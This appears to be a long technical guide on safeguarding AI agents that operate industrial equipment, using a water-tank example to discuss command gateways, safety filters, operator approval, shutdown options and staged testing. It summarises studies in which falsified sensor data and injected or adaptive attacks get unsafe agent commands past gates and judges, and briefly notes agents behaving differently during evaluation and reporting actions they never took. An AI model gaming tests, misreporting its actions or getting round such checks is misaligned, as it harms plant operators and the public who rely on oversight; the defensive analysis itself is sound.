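A false level reading can defeat either filter, because both calculate from the sensor reading rather than the actual water level. If the sensor sticks at 80, *h* stays at 15 and the first filter permits 40 every time. The real tank overflows in 40 minutes, as it did with the range check. A small constant error does less damage. If the sensor always reads 3 too low, the real volume stops at 98, still below the rim.

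The gateway can catch a stuck sensor by comparing the level with the flows. At 40 in and 10 out, the volume should rise by 3 in six minutes. If the reading has not moved, the gateway returns the inflow to 10 and alerts the operator. But an attacker who controls the readings can start them at a false level and raise them at the expected rate. Every check in the gateway would pass, and the screen could show the tank going from 60 to 80 while the real volume goes from 80 to 100.

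### What tests of guardrails have found

The tank's filter is simple because one equation describes the tank. Pandya and colleagues tried to build filters for agents that receive only text descriptions of their surroundings. They trained a small language model, called ReGuard, on the eventual outcomes of actions in a simulator to predict which actions lead to trouble and suggest safer ones. In their main test, it had to steer a simulated car past obstacles. They compared ReGuard with general-purpose models that they only prompted to do the same job.

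| Filter | Drives that safely reached the goal | Safe actions it recognised | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 52% | 58% |

ReGuard did much better than the others, but 18.8% of its drives still ended in failure, and it missed nearly half of the actions from which it couldn't recover. A filter with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2% of drives. A filter learned from examples also lacks the tank's guarantee, which comes from an equation that engineers can check. ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and its training covers only one fixed definition of safety. Engineers should use an equation where they can write one, as they can for the tank.

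Pandya and colleagues also tested a guard that stopped the agent when its next action would cause a crash. The guard had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, and a moving car can't stop instantly. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the guard looked one step ahead and reacted too late. This is the most useful result for plants, since a gateway that waited until the tank held 99 would have the same fault. In another test, the filter advised a simulated driver, and success rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The filter fell well short of full protection there too, partly because the driver could ignore the advice.

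Hong and colleagues studied fixed rules, which they call symbolic guardrails. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% had no requirements precise enough to verify. In three benchmarks that had precise requirements, fixed rules could enforce 74% of them. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call. One airline rule forbids cancelling a trip if the passenger has already flown part of it, which software can check against the booking.

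Agents completed at least as many tasks with such checks as without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal gives the agent clear feedback, so it tries a permitted alternative. Using a better model without the checks helped less. On the airline benchmark's family of tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. None of the three benchmarks involved an industrial plant, and fixed rules could not cover about a quarter of the requirements. At a plant, an agent may also try one value after another until one passes, so the gateway should alert an operator after a few refusals.

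Range checks and filters assess one command at a time, but some harm comes from the order or number of commands. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, control both with a Petri net, a model in which actions use up and produce marks. Each approval is a mark that the authorised action removes. If an operator approves one fill of the tank, the agent uses up the mark when it starts filling. A forged work order for another fill an hour later fails, however persuasive its wording, because no mark is left. A similar rule could require the agent to slow the pump before it closes the outlet valve.

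Gu and Zhu proved that their supervisor, the software that applies the net, keeps the system out of forbidden states for every sequence of requests. The proof holds for a running system under four assumptions, which together require that the net match reality and that nothing bypass the supervisor. Both conditions are harder to ensure in a plant than in an office. A valve that jams half open while its status reads "closed" puts the net in the wrong state, and so does an operator who turns a valve by hand without recording it. The net also doesn't catch a harmful value inside a permitted call, so a plant would still need the safety filter for the flow.

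Gu and Zhu's worked example is an agent that releases software. They found that a safe release needs a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout starts, because an incident may freeze releases in the meantime. The tank needs such a step too, and the six-minute renewal provides it. If a crew starts repairing the main ten minutes into an approved fill, making it unsafe, the gateway can stop the fill. Gu and Zhu also showed that the most permissive safe supervisor can cause far more refused requests than a stricter one, since the agent keeps proposing actions that it can't yet carry out. They derived these results from a mathematical model and did not test them on equipment.

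A second AI model that judges the agent's commands offers no comparable guarantee. The general-purpose models in the driving test failed, with GPT-5 objecting to nearly everything and Llama letting nearly everything through. Those models are old now, and current ones would probably do better. But if the judge reads the same work order as the agent, text injected into it may mislead both. With the smallest model in the acetone-plant trial, a language-model judge was worse than no check.

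An AI judge can still detect problems that no rule covers, such as a work order that mentions a fire crew on a day when no fire service has called. It is best placed before the fixed rules, where it can hold a suspicious request for an operator to review but can't approve anything the rules forbid. It should not be able to hold a request to lower the flow, because the delay could cause an overflow.

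### Keeping the safety system out of reach

The gateway, the filter and the supervisor all depend on software and readings that a fault or an attacker can affect. The level trip is the backup if all three fail together, but it can serve that purpose only if neither the agent nor anyone who takes control of the agent can change the trip.

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, called Triton or Trisis, could change the program inside Triconex safety controllers, which Schneider Electric makes. CISA lists it among malware designed for plant equipment. The attackers gained network access to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers and worked from there. The controllers had a physical key switch to block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

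The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt. If the malware had worked without causing that fault, the plant could have kept running with safety controllers that the attackers could alter, and it might have had no protection against a later dangerous condition.

The Triton attack did not involve an AI agent, but anyone who took control of an unapproved agent on the computer that programs the safety controllers would have the engineer's access to those controllers.

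Even without an attacker, an agent that can bypass the trip makes an overflow much more likely. In the earlier layer-of-protection calculation, where the agent could hide the high-level alarm, the estimate was 0.00438 overflows a year. If the same agent can also bypass the trip, the estimate rises to 0.0876 a year (about one overflow every 11 years), which is 876 times the target.

Separating control systems from safety systems is one of the uses of fine-grained network divisions in the zero trust guide. For a plant with an agent, this means:

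- The agent has no account, tool or network route that leads to the safety system.
- The computer that programs the safety system runs no agent and has no email or web access.
- The key switch stays in the position that blocks changes, and a named person keeps the key.
- Status information leaves the safety system in one direction only.

The gateway needs one-way status information to refuse higher flows while technicians have the trip out of service for testing. For the tank, a hard-wired float switch is even better because it has no program to change. A plant that uses one device for both ordinary control and safety should block its agent from writing to that device, at least until the plant adds separate protection.

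The zero trust guide suggests that if a plant discovers an intruder on its safety network, shutting down early may limit the loss to money. An intruder on an isolated engineering computer may not justify a shutdown. At the tank, stopping the pump eventually leaves customers without water, so operators need to plan even a shutdown in advance.

### The same protections in a home

A household can rarely put a data diode or a command gateway between its thermostat and the manufacturer's cloud, so the owner has to rely on the account's permissions and the limits built into the devices.

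Some manufacturers let an owner share a single device with a guest. The agent should then have a guest account for the heater instead of the owner's login, so that it can't unlock the front door. An agent that only reports temperatures needs just a read-only role, if the manufacturer offers one. Home devices usually don't offer short-lived permissions, but the owner can withdraw the agent's access when it isn't needed, such as before a two-week holiday.

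Limits set in the device replace the gateway's range check. A thermostat that accepts only 16 to 22 degrees will ignore a request for 35, whether it comes from the agent or from someone who has broken into the cloud service. But if the agent's account can change those limits, it can raise the maximum and then request 35. A limit that takes a separate PIN to change is safer, and one set by a switch on the device is safer still. For a lock, the most effective limit is to turn off remote unlocking.

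A technically skilled owner can use a home hub as a small gateway that holds the devices' credentials. The hub could offer the agent one function, such as heating the living room to between 16 and 22 degrees for up to two hours, after which the hub would return to the normal schedule by itself. The owner has to keep the hub's software up to date, since anyone who breaks into it controls every device behind it.

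Homes also have protective devices. Many electric heaters contain a thermal cut-out, a switch that disconnects the power when the heater gets too hot, and no app can override it. Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms are more exposed, because some connected models let people silence them from a phone. An agent with this access could suppress a warning, like the agent that hides the tank's high-level alarm, and the residents may be asleep. These alarms should stay off any account the agent can use.

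## Approving commands, stopping the agent and running without it

A command gateway can block a flow that would overfill the tank, but it has no rule about the crew repairing the main today. An operator may know about the crew, which is the best reason to require approval before an agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends approval points for higher-risk actions and a way to halt the agent. Approval protects the plant only if the approver has the time and skill to judge the command, information that doesn't come from the agent, and the power to refuse.

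### What an approver needs

Suppose an agent manages several tanks and sends the operator one proposal a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes four hours, and the operator also has to deal with alarms and phone calls. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, about five wrong ones arrive per shift, and an operator who catches nine out of ten still approves about one every two shifts. Spending ten seconds on each proposal cuts the work to 80 minutes, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the tank's name and the number.

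Proposals may also arrive in bunches. If ten come at once, the operator starts on the last one after four and a half minutes. This delay is harmless if the last proposal is to start filling a tank holding steady at 80. But if the pump is already running at 70, a tank at 80 overflows in 20 minutes and a tank at 95 in 5. If the last proposal is to slow the pump when the tank is at 95, the operator would start on it 30 seconds before the overflow. The agent should therefore be able to lower the flow to 10 without approval.

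A proposal can also go out of date while it waits. A flow of 40 may be fine if the tank is at 80 when the agent proposes it, but not if the tank has reached 92 by the time the operator approves it. Approvals should expire after a few minutes, and the gateway should repeat its checks just before it sends the command.

Giving operators more time to approve a command doesn't help if they see only what the agent sees. If a tank's level sensor is stuck, the agent's proposal, its explanation and the operator's screen will all reflect the same wrong reading. The operator needs to check the level against an independent source, such as a second level sensor, a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank or a colleague at the pumping station.

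Operators also need to know that they may refuse a command. At the ENEOS chemical plant, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. If a supervisor asks for reasons after every refusal but never after an approval, operators will learn to approve. The plant should put its rules on refusals in writing. A refusal should leave the tank in a safe condition, with the flow at 10.

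### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The skill to judge a command is harder to ensure, because automation tends to erode it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, with examples mainly from process plants and aircraft.

She argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they must now also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automation makes both new tasks harder by removing the daily work that would have prepared operators for them.

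Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observes, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

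Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. If a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, an operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This objection is strongest for purpose-built controllers like the one at ENEOS, whose valve movements surprised experienced staff. It is weaker for a language-model agent that proposes a flow of 20, because an operator can work out what that flow will do.

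Taking over requires practice. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for several years may have become inexperienced again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

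Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The tank may overflow sooner than that, so an operator who has to take over without warning must act on very little information. That is enough to stop the tank's pump, but it may not be enough to steady a distillation column.

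Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Large numbers of flashing alarm lights also confuse people. One fault at the tank could set off alarms for level, flow and pressure while the agent is still sending proposals. The gateway could hold back any proposal to raise a flow until the operator has dealt with the alarms.

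*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from earlier research, not from an experiment, and it predates language models by decades, so it doesn't show how often a present-day operator would approve a bad command. But the mechanism it describes depends on people's memory and attention, which haven't changed. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. If an agent handles every fill correctly for a year, the operators get no practice filling the tank by hand during that year.

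### Fewer approvals, each worth more

An agent can ask the operator to approve a whole plan with fixed limits instead of each setpoint. For example, it could propose to fill the tank from 80 to 90 within 90 minutes at a flow of no more than 20, and to return the flow to 10 if the outlet valve closes or two level readings differ by more than 2 cubic metres. Because each setpoint expires after six minutes, an hour's filling takes ten commands. The operator approves the plan once, and the gateway checks every command against it.

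If the 480 proposals were all commands of this kind, they could be grouped into 48 plans. The operator could spend two minutes on each, four times as long as before, and finish in 96 minutes instead of four hours. A plan is also easier to judge. For example, an operator can work out that filling at 40 for an hour would raise the tank from 80 to 110, above its capacity of 100.

However, one careless approval now covers an hour of commands instead of six minutes. The gateway must therefore enforce the limits that the operator reads in the plan, and the operator must be able to cancel the plan while it is running.

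The plant can also sort decisions by risk. The gateway can handle reductions and small increases on its own and list them for the operator at the end of the shift. The operator reviews faster fills one plan at a time. If a command could hurt someone within minutes, such as closing the outlet valve, the agent may describe it but the operator has to enter it. An "approve all" button would undo this sorting, because the operator could approve one dangerous request along with thirty harmless ones.

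For the plans that remain, the approval screen could require the operator to type in the level from the second gauge. Since people can copy numbers without noticing them, software should compare the typed level with the one used in the agent's proposal. If the proposal is based on a level of 80 and the operator types 90, the gateway rejects the plan and prompts someone to check the sensors.

The refusal rate gives some indication of whether operators are checking plans properly. If one plan in a hundred is wrong and an operator sees 48 a shift, they should refuse about one every two shifts. A hundred shifts without a refusal means either the agent is much better than expected or nobody is reading the plans. The plant could find out which by adding deliberately wrong plans, which the gateway would block if someone approved them. But Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's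 failures makes operators distrust it, so the plant should use these plans mainly in training and only rarely in live work.

### Four ways to stop

"Stop the agent" can mean at least four things. Suppose the tank holds 80 and the agent is filling it at a flow of 40 when the operator decides to intervene.

| Act | What happens at the tank | Where it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the agent's access | No new commands arrive, and the flow returns to 10 only if the setpoint expires | A machine that the agent controls continuously |
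| Hold the last setting | The flow stays at 40, and the tank overflows in 40 minutes | Anything that is filling, heating up or moving |
| Return to ordinary automation | The PLC sets the flow to 10 and the level stays steady | A plant whose automation relies on a faulty sensor or an altered program |
| Shut the equipment down | The pump stops, and customers have water for 8 hours | A pump that cools a reactor |

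SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* lists manual control, a frozen setting and an isolated observation mode as possible fallbacks for a faulty model. Freezing the tank's flow is a good choice at 10, which matches what customers draw, but causes the accident at 40. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each command and each state the equipment may be in before they connect the agent.

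Cutting access is the quickest way to stop the agent, but it can leave a job half done. If the agent has stopped one pump but not yet started its replacement, neither will be running. The gateway also has to delete any requests still waiting in its mailbox, or it might carry out a command from an agent that the operator has already disconnected.

To return to ordinary automation, the PLC must have its own stored flow setpoint. If it takes over the agent's last setpoint instead, it will keep the flow at 40.

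The operator should also review the agent's actions over the past day, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. Suppose a pipe leaks 5 cubic metres an hour and the agent has been keeping the tank at 90 cubic metres with a flow of 15 an hour. The level looks normal until the operator disconnects the agent and the flow returns to 10. The tank then loses 5 cubic metres an hour and is empty after 18 hours. Someone who doesn't know about the leak might blame the disconnection.

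Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Operators can shut the process down by hand if it can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built. By the same test, engineers shouldn't connect an agent unless they can name an acceptable way to stop it.

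If a company disconnects its agents from 100,000 heaters at once and every heater switches off, the grid instantly loses 200 megawatts of demand. The company should spread the disconnections over half an hour, as it would when switching the heaters on. A resident can withdraw the agent's authorisation in the manufacturer's app, but the heater may then hold its last temperature throughout a two-week holiday unless the thermostat has its own schedule.

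### An agent that decides when to restart a process

An attacker may move faster than an operator can investigate, so some researchers want software to decide whether to intervene. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent built for this purpose and trained at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The agent is a small, specialized controller, not a language model.

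The agent defends a software replica of a plant network with three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering computer), two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer and one for each PLC. It gets no reading of the water level. It then chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its login credentials and network address. This can remove the attacker but can also interrupt the process.

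Le and Stadler ran attacks on the replica for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. They estimated that learning how traffic depends on the full state of the network would take about 100 million observations, so they measured only how it depends on the attacker's current action. They used these measurements in a faster simulation, where training the agent took about an hour. The agent learned to minimize the following penalties.

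| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per period |
| Agent resets a computer | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank's process | 3 |

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and revises them after each set of counts. Le and Stadler ran it on the replica 20 times against each of three types of attacker. Its total penalty came close to that of an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. The agent performed worse on the replica than in the simulation, as they had expected.

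Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, but defenders don't get such a model from real attackers. Le and Stadler did not study whether the agent would work on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

The bigger problem for a plant is the harm a wrong restart can do. The penalty is 10 for leaving a corrupted process alone for one period and 3 for resetting it, so a reset is worthwhile once the chance of corruption exceeds 30%. Just above that threshold, nearly seven in ten resets would restart a healthy process. The published results are total penalties, which don't show how often healthy processes were reset.

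The penalty of 3 for a reset is also the same whether the tank is half full or a fire crew is drawing from it. Le and Stadler left operational safety for future work. At the water works, restarting the PLC during a fill could leave the pump running unregulated. If the penalty were 30, even a process that was certainly corrupted would have to stay that way for three periods before a reset was worthwhile. An attacker who knew how the agent worked might also imitate attack traffic to make the agent interrupt the plant.

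Pogorelec suggests that the most transferable part is the running estimate of the probability that an attacker has broken into each computer. A screen could show this estimate to an operator, who would then decide whether to restart the computer. This fits the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners, which want people to approve system resets, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The tank usually allows time for this, since even five minutes is ten of the agent's 30-second periods. A process that can do harm within 30 seconds would need a protective trip, because both the operator and this agent would be too slow.

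### Running by hand

If an attack disables the SCADA server as well as the agent, people may have to run the equipment by hand, and few plants are sure they can. In the 2026 SANS survey, 15% of respondents could fully do so beyond 48 hours.

According to Zorz, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether they could keep critical processes producing safely without a central control system. About a third (34%) rated themselves partially capable, and 40% didn't know. So the survey doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail. The 40% may be the more worrying figure, because it suggests that many plants have never tried operating this way.

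SANS instead asked senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their company's office IT. Everyone who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. Losing the office network is less serious than losing the SCADA server, so the two groups don't necessarily contradict each other. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that SANS didn't disclose how many executives responded, and that several of the survey's seven vendor sponsors sell tools for monitoring plants.

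Water facilities may be better prepared than most. In another survey, SANS found that 61% of them had confirmed by testing that they could run manually without their usual control screens. SANS did not specify a minimum time in that question, which may explain much of the difference from 15%.

Even 48 hours may be too short. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey disabled the facility or a system for 8 to 30 days, and 11% did so for one to three months. Staffing a pumping station around the clock takes six eight-hour shifts for 48 hours and 90 for 30 days.

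The tank is fairly easy to run by hand. Someone sets the pump to 10 cubic metres an hour at the station and reads the gauge. If customers draw 12, the tank loses 2 cubic metres an hour and would take 40 hours to empty from 80 cubic metres, so a reading every four hours is plenty. But the column at ENEOS would need a round of valve adjustments every 15 minutes, or about 192 in 48 hours. A plant should work out how much work its own equipment would take to run by hand before it counts on doing so.

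Running without the agent also depends on who is available. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. The executives reported that plant managers and frontline operators have to attend 58% of incident exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security. The people who would turn the valves are therefore often missing from the exercises. Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, cautioned against treating untested assumptions as capabilities.

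Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that isn't feasible. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should also practise general problem-solving strategies. At the tank, each operator could do one fill a week without the agent. Once a quarter, the team could run the station for a few hours with their SCADA screens switched off, while a colleague monitors SCADA from another room in case something goes wrong.

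The fallback also has to cover services that another company runs. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) cites the 2025 attack on Collins Aerospace, in which the loss of one supplier's software caused weeks of cancelled and delayed flights. A waterworks whose agent runs in a vendor's cloud should be able to keep operating if the vendor's service is unavailable for a month.

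### An incident at the tank

In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) found that 66% of respondents had backup or recovery procedures for their control systems, but only 31% had site-level playbooks for cyber incidents.

Suppose the high-level alarm sounds at 2 a.m. with the tank at 91. The flow meter shows 70, although the gateway allows at most 40. The operator can't yet know whether the cause is the agent, an intruder or a fault. At this rate the tank overflows in nine minutes, or eight if the reading is a minute old. The operator should therefore know the first two steps by heart and work out the cause later.

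1. Take manual control and set the flow to 10. The gateway then refuses the agent's requests. If the flow meter hasn't dropped within two minutes, stop the pump with a switch that doesn't depend on the SCADA server. Customers still have about nine hours of water.

2. Check the level on the second gauge, or ask someone at the station to look. If the readings disagree, use the higher one to judge the risk of an overflow and the lower one to judge how long the water will last.

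3. Cut off the agent. Withdraw its permission at the gateway, delete its waiting requests and disable its credentials. Do the same at every other tank it manages, after checking that each can safely return to its stored flow. Disconnect any engineer's laptop with an agent that has access to the controls.

4. Warn the people who could be hurt or who depend on the water: crews working on the main, operators of connected pumps, and the fire service if the pump is off.

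5. Choose how to keep running. If the PLC's program matches the saved copy and the sensors agree, return to ordinary automation. Otherwise send someone to run the pump by hand. Don't restart the PLC just to see whether that helps.

6. Save the records before anyone repairs or reinstalls anything. These include the gateway and SCADA logs, the PLC's current program, the chat with the agent, its stored memory, the documents it read and the version of its model.

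7. Trace the command. If the gateway's log contains the flow of 70, somebody has changed the rule or the rule has a fault. If it doesn't, the command took another route, and the plant should assume an intruder until it finds out otherwise. The agent's own explanation is not enough to settle the matter, because agents have reported actions they never took.

8. Reconnect the agent only after someone has found and removed the cause. Start with read-only access, then let it propose plans, and restore its permission to change the flow last. If nobody can find the cause, leave the agent disconnected and fill the tank with the PLC's ordinary program.

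## Testing the agent before and after it is connected

A new agent should get its permissions one at a time, as an agent does after an incident, and should have to pass a test at each step before going further. CISA and its partners advise owners to try an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic equipment outside production, before using it in the live plant. For the tank, this could take five stages.

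| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What should halt progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the tank, pump and valve | Errors of reasoning, order and arithmetic | Anything the model leaves out, such as a sticking valve | An overflow or an empty tank that the agent caused |
| Hardware in the loop: the real PLC and gateway with simulated water | Wrong units, lost messages, setpoints that don't expire | Real pipes, paperwork and operators | A flow that differs from the accepted request without an alarm |
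| Running beside the plant: real readings, commands recorded but not sent | How the agent handles real work orders and bad sensors | The effects of its own commands | A harmful command that the gateway would have passed |
| Limited live commands: flows of 10 to 20 on one tank, by day | How the pump, the tank and the operators respond | Nights, storms, fires and operators who have stopped watching | A trip, an unsafe flow at the PLC, or a takeover nobody can explain |
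| Wider authority: nights, then flows up to 40, then a second tank | Effects of one tank on another | Events rarer than the running time | Any of the same events, or more near misses than before |

Before each stage begins, the team should write down which results would require a halt, because people find it easy to explain away one bad fill after three weeks of good ones.

A simulation has to include the equipment as well as the commands. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write PLC programs for 100 simulated machine tasks. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper is slower than usual, the lift goes up without the workpiece, even though every command came in the right order. Among runs of GPT-5.5's programs that had passed a basic check of their form and connections, 37% failed the task or broke a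 safety rule. Another system wrote both a program and its checks and misread the same sensor in both, so the program passed the checks but then got stuck. An engineer should therefore set the pass criteria for the tank, rather than the agent or its model.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real controller, which may accept a value that has no lasting effect on the process, as Zhou and colleagues found. At this stage, testers can also unplug a network cable mid-fill and check that the PLC returns the flow to 10 after six minutes.

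When an agent runs beside the plant without controlling it, it can mistake the effects of the operator's decisions for faults. Suppose the tank holds 80 and the agent requests a flow of 20, but the operator keeps it at 10. An hour later the tank still holds 80. To the agent this looks like a stuck sensor or a blocked pipe, so its next command responds to an apparent fault that would not have arisen if the operator had followed its request. Engineers can avoid this by restarting the agent before each decision, or by simulating the rest of the fill from the point where the agent and operator differed.

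### How much a clean trial can show

Suppose the agent then runs the real tank for 30 days without sending a dangerous command. If dangerous commands come at a constant rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty days are 720 hours, so the bound is 3/720 an hour, or about 36 dangerous commands a year.

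| Time without a failure | Upper bound, dangerous commands a year |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 36 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 |
| 34 years | 0.0876 |

The last row corresponds to 1 failure in 100,000 hours, the best rate that analysts may assume for ordinary control. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure. Confirming even the deliberately bad rate suggested earlier for an agent, one dangerous command a year, takes three years without a dangerous command. A single failure during the trial raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which lengthens the 34-year trial to 54 years.

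The figure of 36 failures a year is an upper bound, not an estimate. An agent that goes a month without a failure may have a much lower failure rate, but one month is too short to distinguish it from an agent whose rate is only slightly lower.

The protection around the agent is much easier to test. If a float switch may fail at most 1 time in 88, about 264 tests without a failure are enough, and at ten minutes each they take 44 hours. These tests don't cover years of rust, so the switch still needs regular checks. But in a month, a plant will get far more evidence from testing the switch than from watching the agent.

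A company that runs agents in many homes collects operating hours faster. Running them in 1,000 homes for 30 days gives 720,000 home-hours, which would put the bound at 1 failure per 240,000 home-hours. This assumes that the agents fail independently, which may not be true if they are built on the same model. A test in 1,000 homes also can't show what happens to the grid when 100,000 heaters switch on together.

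### Rare faults and attackers

The calculation assumes that the trial contains the same mix of conditions as later service, but a short trial cannot contain that mix. If the level sensor sticks about once in two years, a 30-day trial has a 4% chance of including such a fault. An agent that mishandles every stuck sensor would still pass 96% of the time.

Engineers can instead simulate the fault, although this covers only faults that somebody has thought of. If the agent handles 60 different cases of a stuck sensor without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/60, or 5% per case. If a sensor sticks once every two years, stuck sensors would lead to at most 0.025 failures a year, a bound that no practical live trial could establish. The cases have to differ in level, flow, time and the work orders that the agent reads, because 60 copies of one case are closer to one test than to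 60. Engineers also need to run each case several times, since the same readings can lead to different tool calls. If the agent fails a case one time in five, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, and ten runs miss it 11% of the time.

To test for false readings, the simulated tank needs two levels, the true one and the one that the agent and the gateway receive. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, modelled an electricity network this way. A gate (software that approves or refuses each action) received requests to let solar panels export more power and simulated the effect on voltage. Xia then falsified the data from the solar equipment. The gate also checked for bad data, but it approved 95% of the unsafe requests because it relied on the same falsified data as the requester.

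A second gate also used readings from independent meters and approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests. It rejected 22% of safe requests, all within 1% of the voltage limit. Xia had deliberately set the requests close to that limit, so everyday rates would be lower. But attacks Xia designed for this gate exposed another weakness, and even after a fix they got 20% of unsafe requests approved. A tester who doesn't know the gateway's rules will probably overestimate its safety in the same way.

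Ordinary hours show how an agent responds to an attack only if one happens to occur. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under attack in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all using the same language model, filled the operators' roles while an attacker sent them messages. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six safety functions of the kind a real control room has to maintain. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended in such a loss.

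Testing with recorded attacks may understate the danger. When the attacker could adapt to the model it faced, the plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 11.4% and 8.7% when recorded attacks were replayed. The two experiments used different sets of sessions, so the gap does not measure exactly how much adapting adds. The simulator was also text only, the models were small, and no human operator could step in. A plant can still use this method by letting testers adapt their attacks and scoring what happens to the simulated tank rather than whether the agent's replies sound safe.

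### Agents that behave differently in tests

ASD's ACSC warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get a good result. This is a warning rather than a measured finding, but it matters here because an agent could recognise every stage before the fourth as a test. An agent may also look worse in a test than it would be in service, since models in the incidents at Anthropic acted recklessly when they mistook real systems for a simulation.

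Engineers can make it harder for the agent to tell a test from live operation. The test tools should have the same names, delays and error messages as the live ones, and if the live tools return the words "LIVE PLANT", the test tools should too. This is safe as long as the agent under test has no route to the real pump. The team can then compare the agent's behavior across stages. If it requested flows above 20 in 1% of decisions in simulation but does so in 6% when running alongside the plant, either something about the simulation was unrealistic or the agent recognized it as a test. In both cases, the simulation results are a poor guide to the agent's behavior on the live plant until someone finds the cause.

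### What a change does to earlier evidence

Engineers can test a relay or a trained controller once and then freeze that version, but this doesn't work for an AI agent. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, points out that an agent's behaviour depends on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it delegates to, all of which change.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and came to a similar view. An agent that keeps memories changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. A plant may therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in service. They conclude that testing can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent behaves well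 within a bounded task, but not broad claims about a whole system.

Replacing the model is the most drastic change. Of the 149 attacks that Lee and colleagues replayed, 50 succeeded against at least one of the four models, 37 of these against exactly one, and none against all four. Two models with almost the same score therefore failed mostly against different attacks. The effect of guardrails also depended on the model. In the experiment with adapting attackers, the same ten protective layers lowered the attackers' success rate by 6.9 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A plant that switches models because the new one scores as well as the old can no longer rely on most of what it knew about the agent's weak points.

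A new prompt or tool can matter as much. One added sentence, such as "keep the tank as full as possible", might make the agent request higher flows than it did in the trial. A new tool adds commands that nobody has analysed, and its description also influences the agent's other choices.

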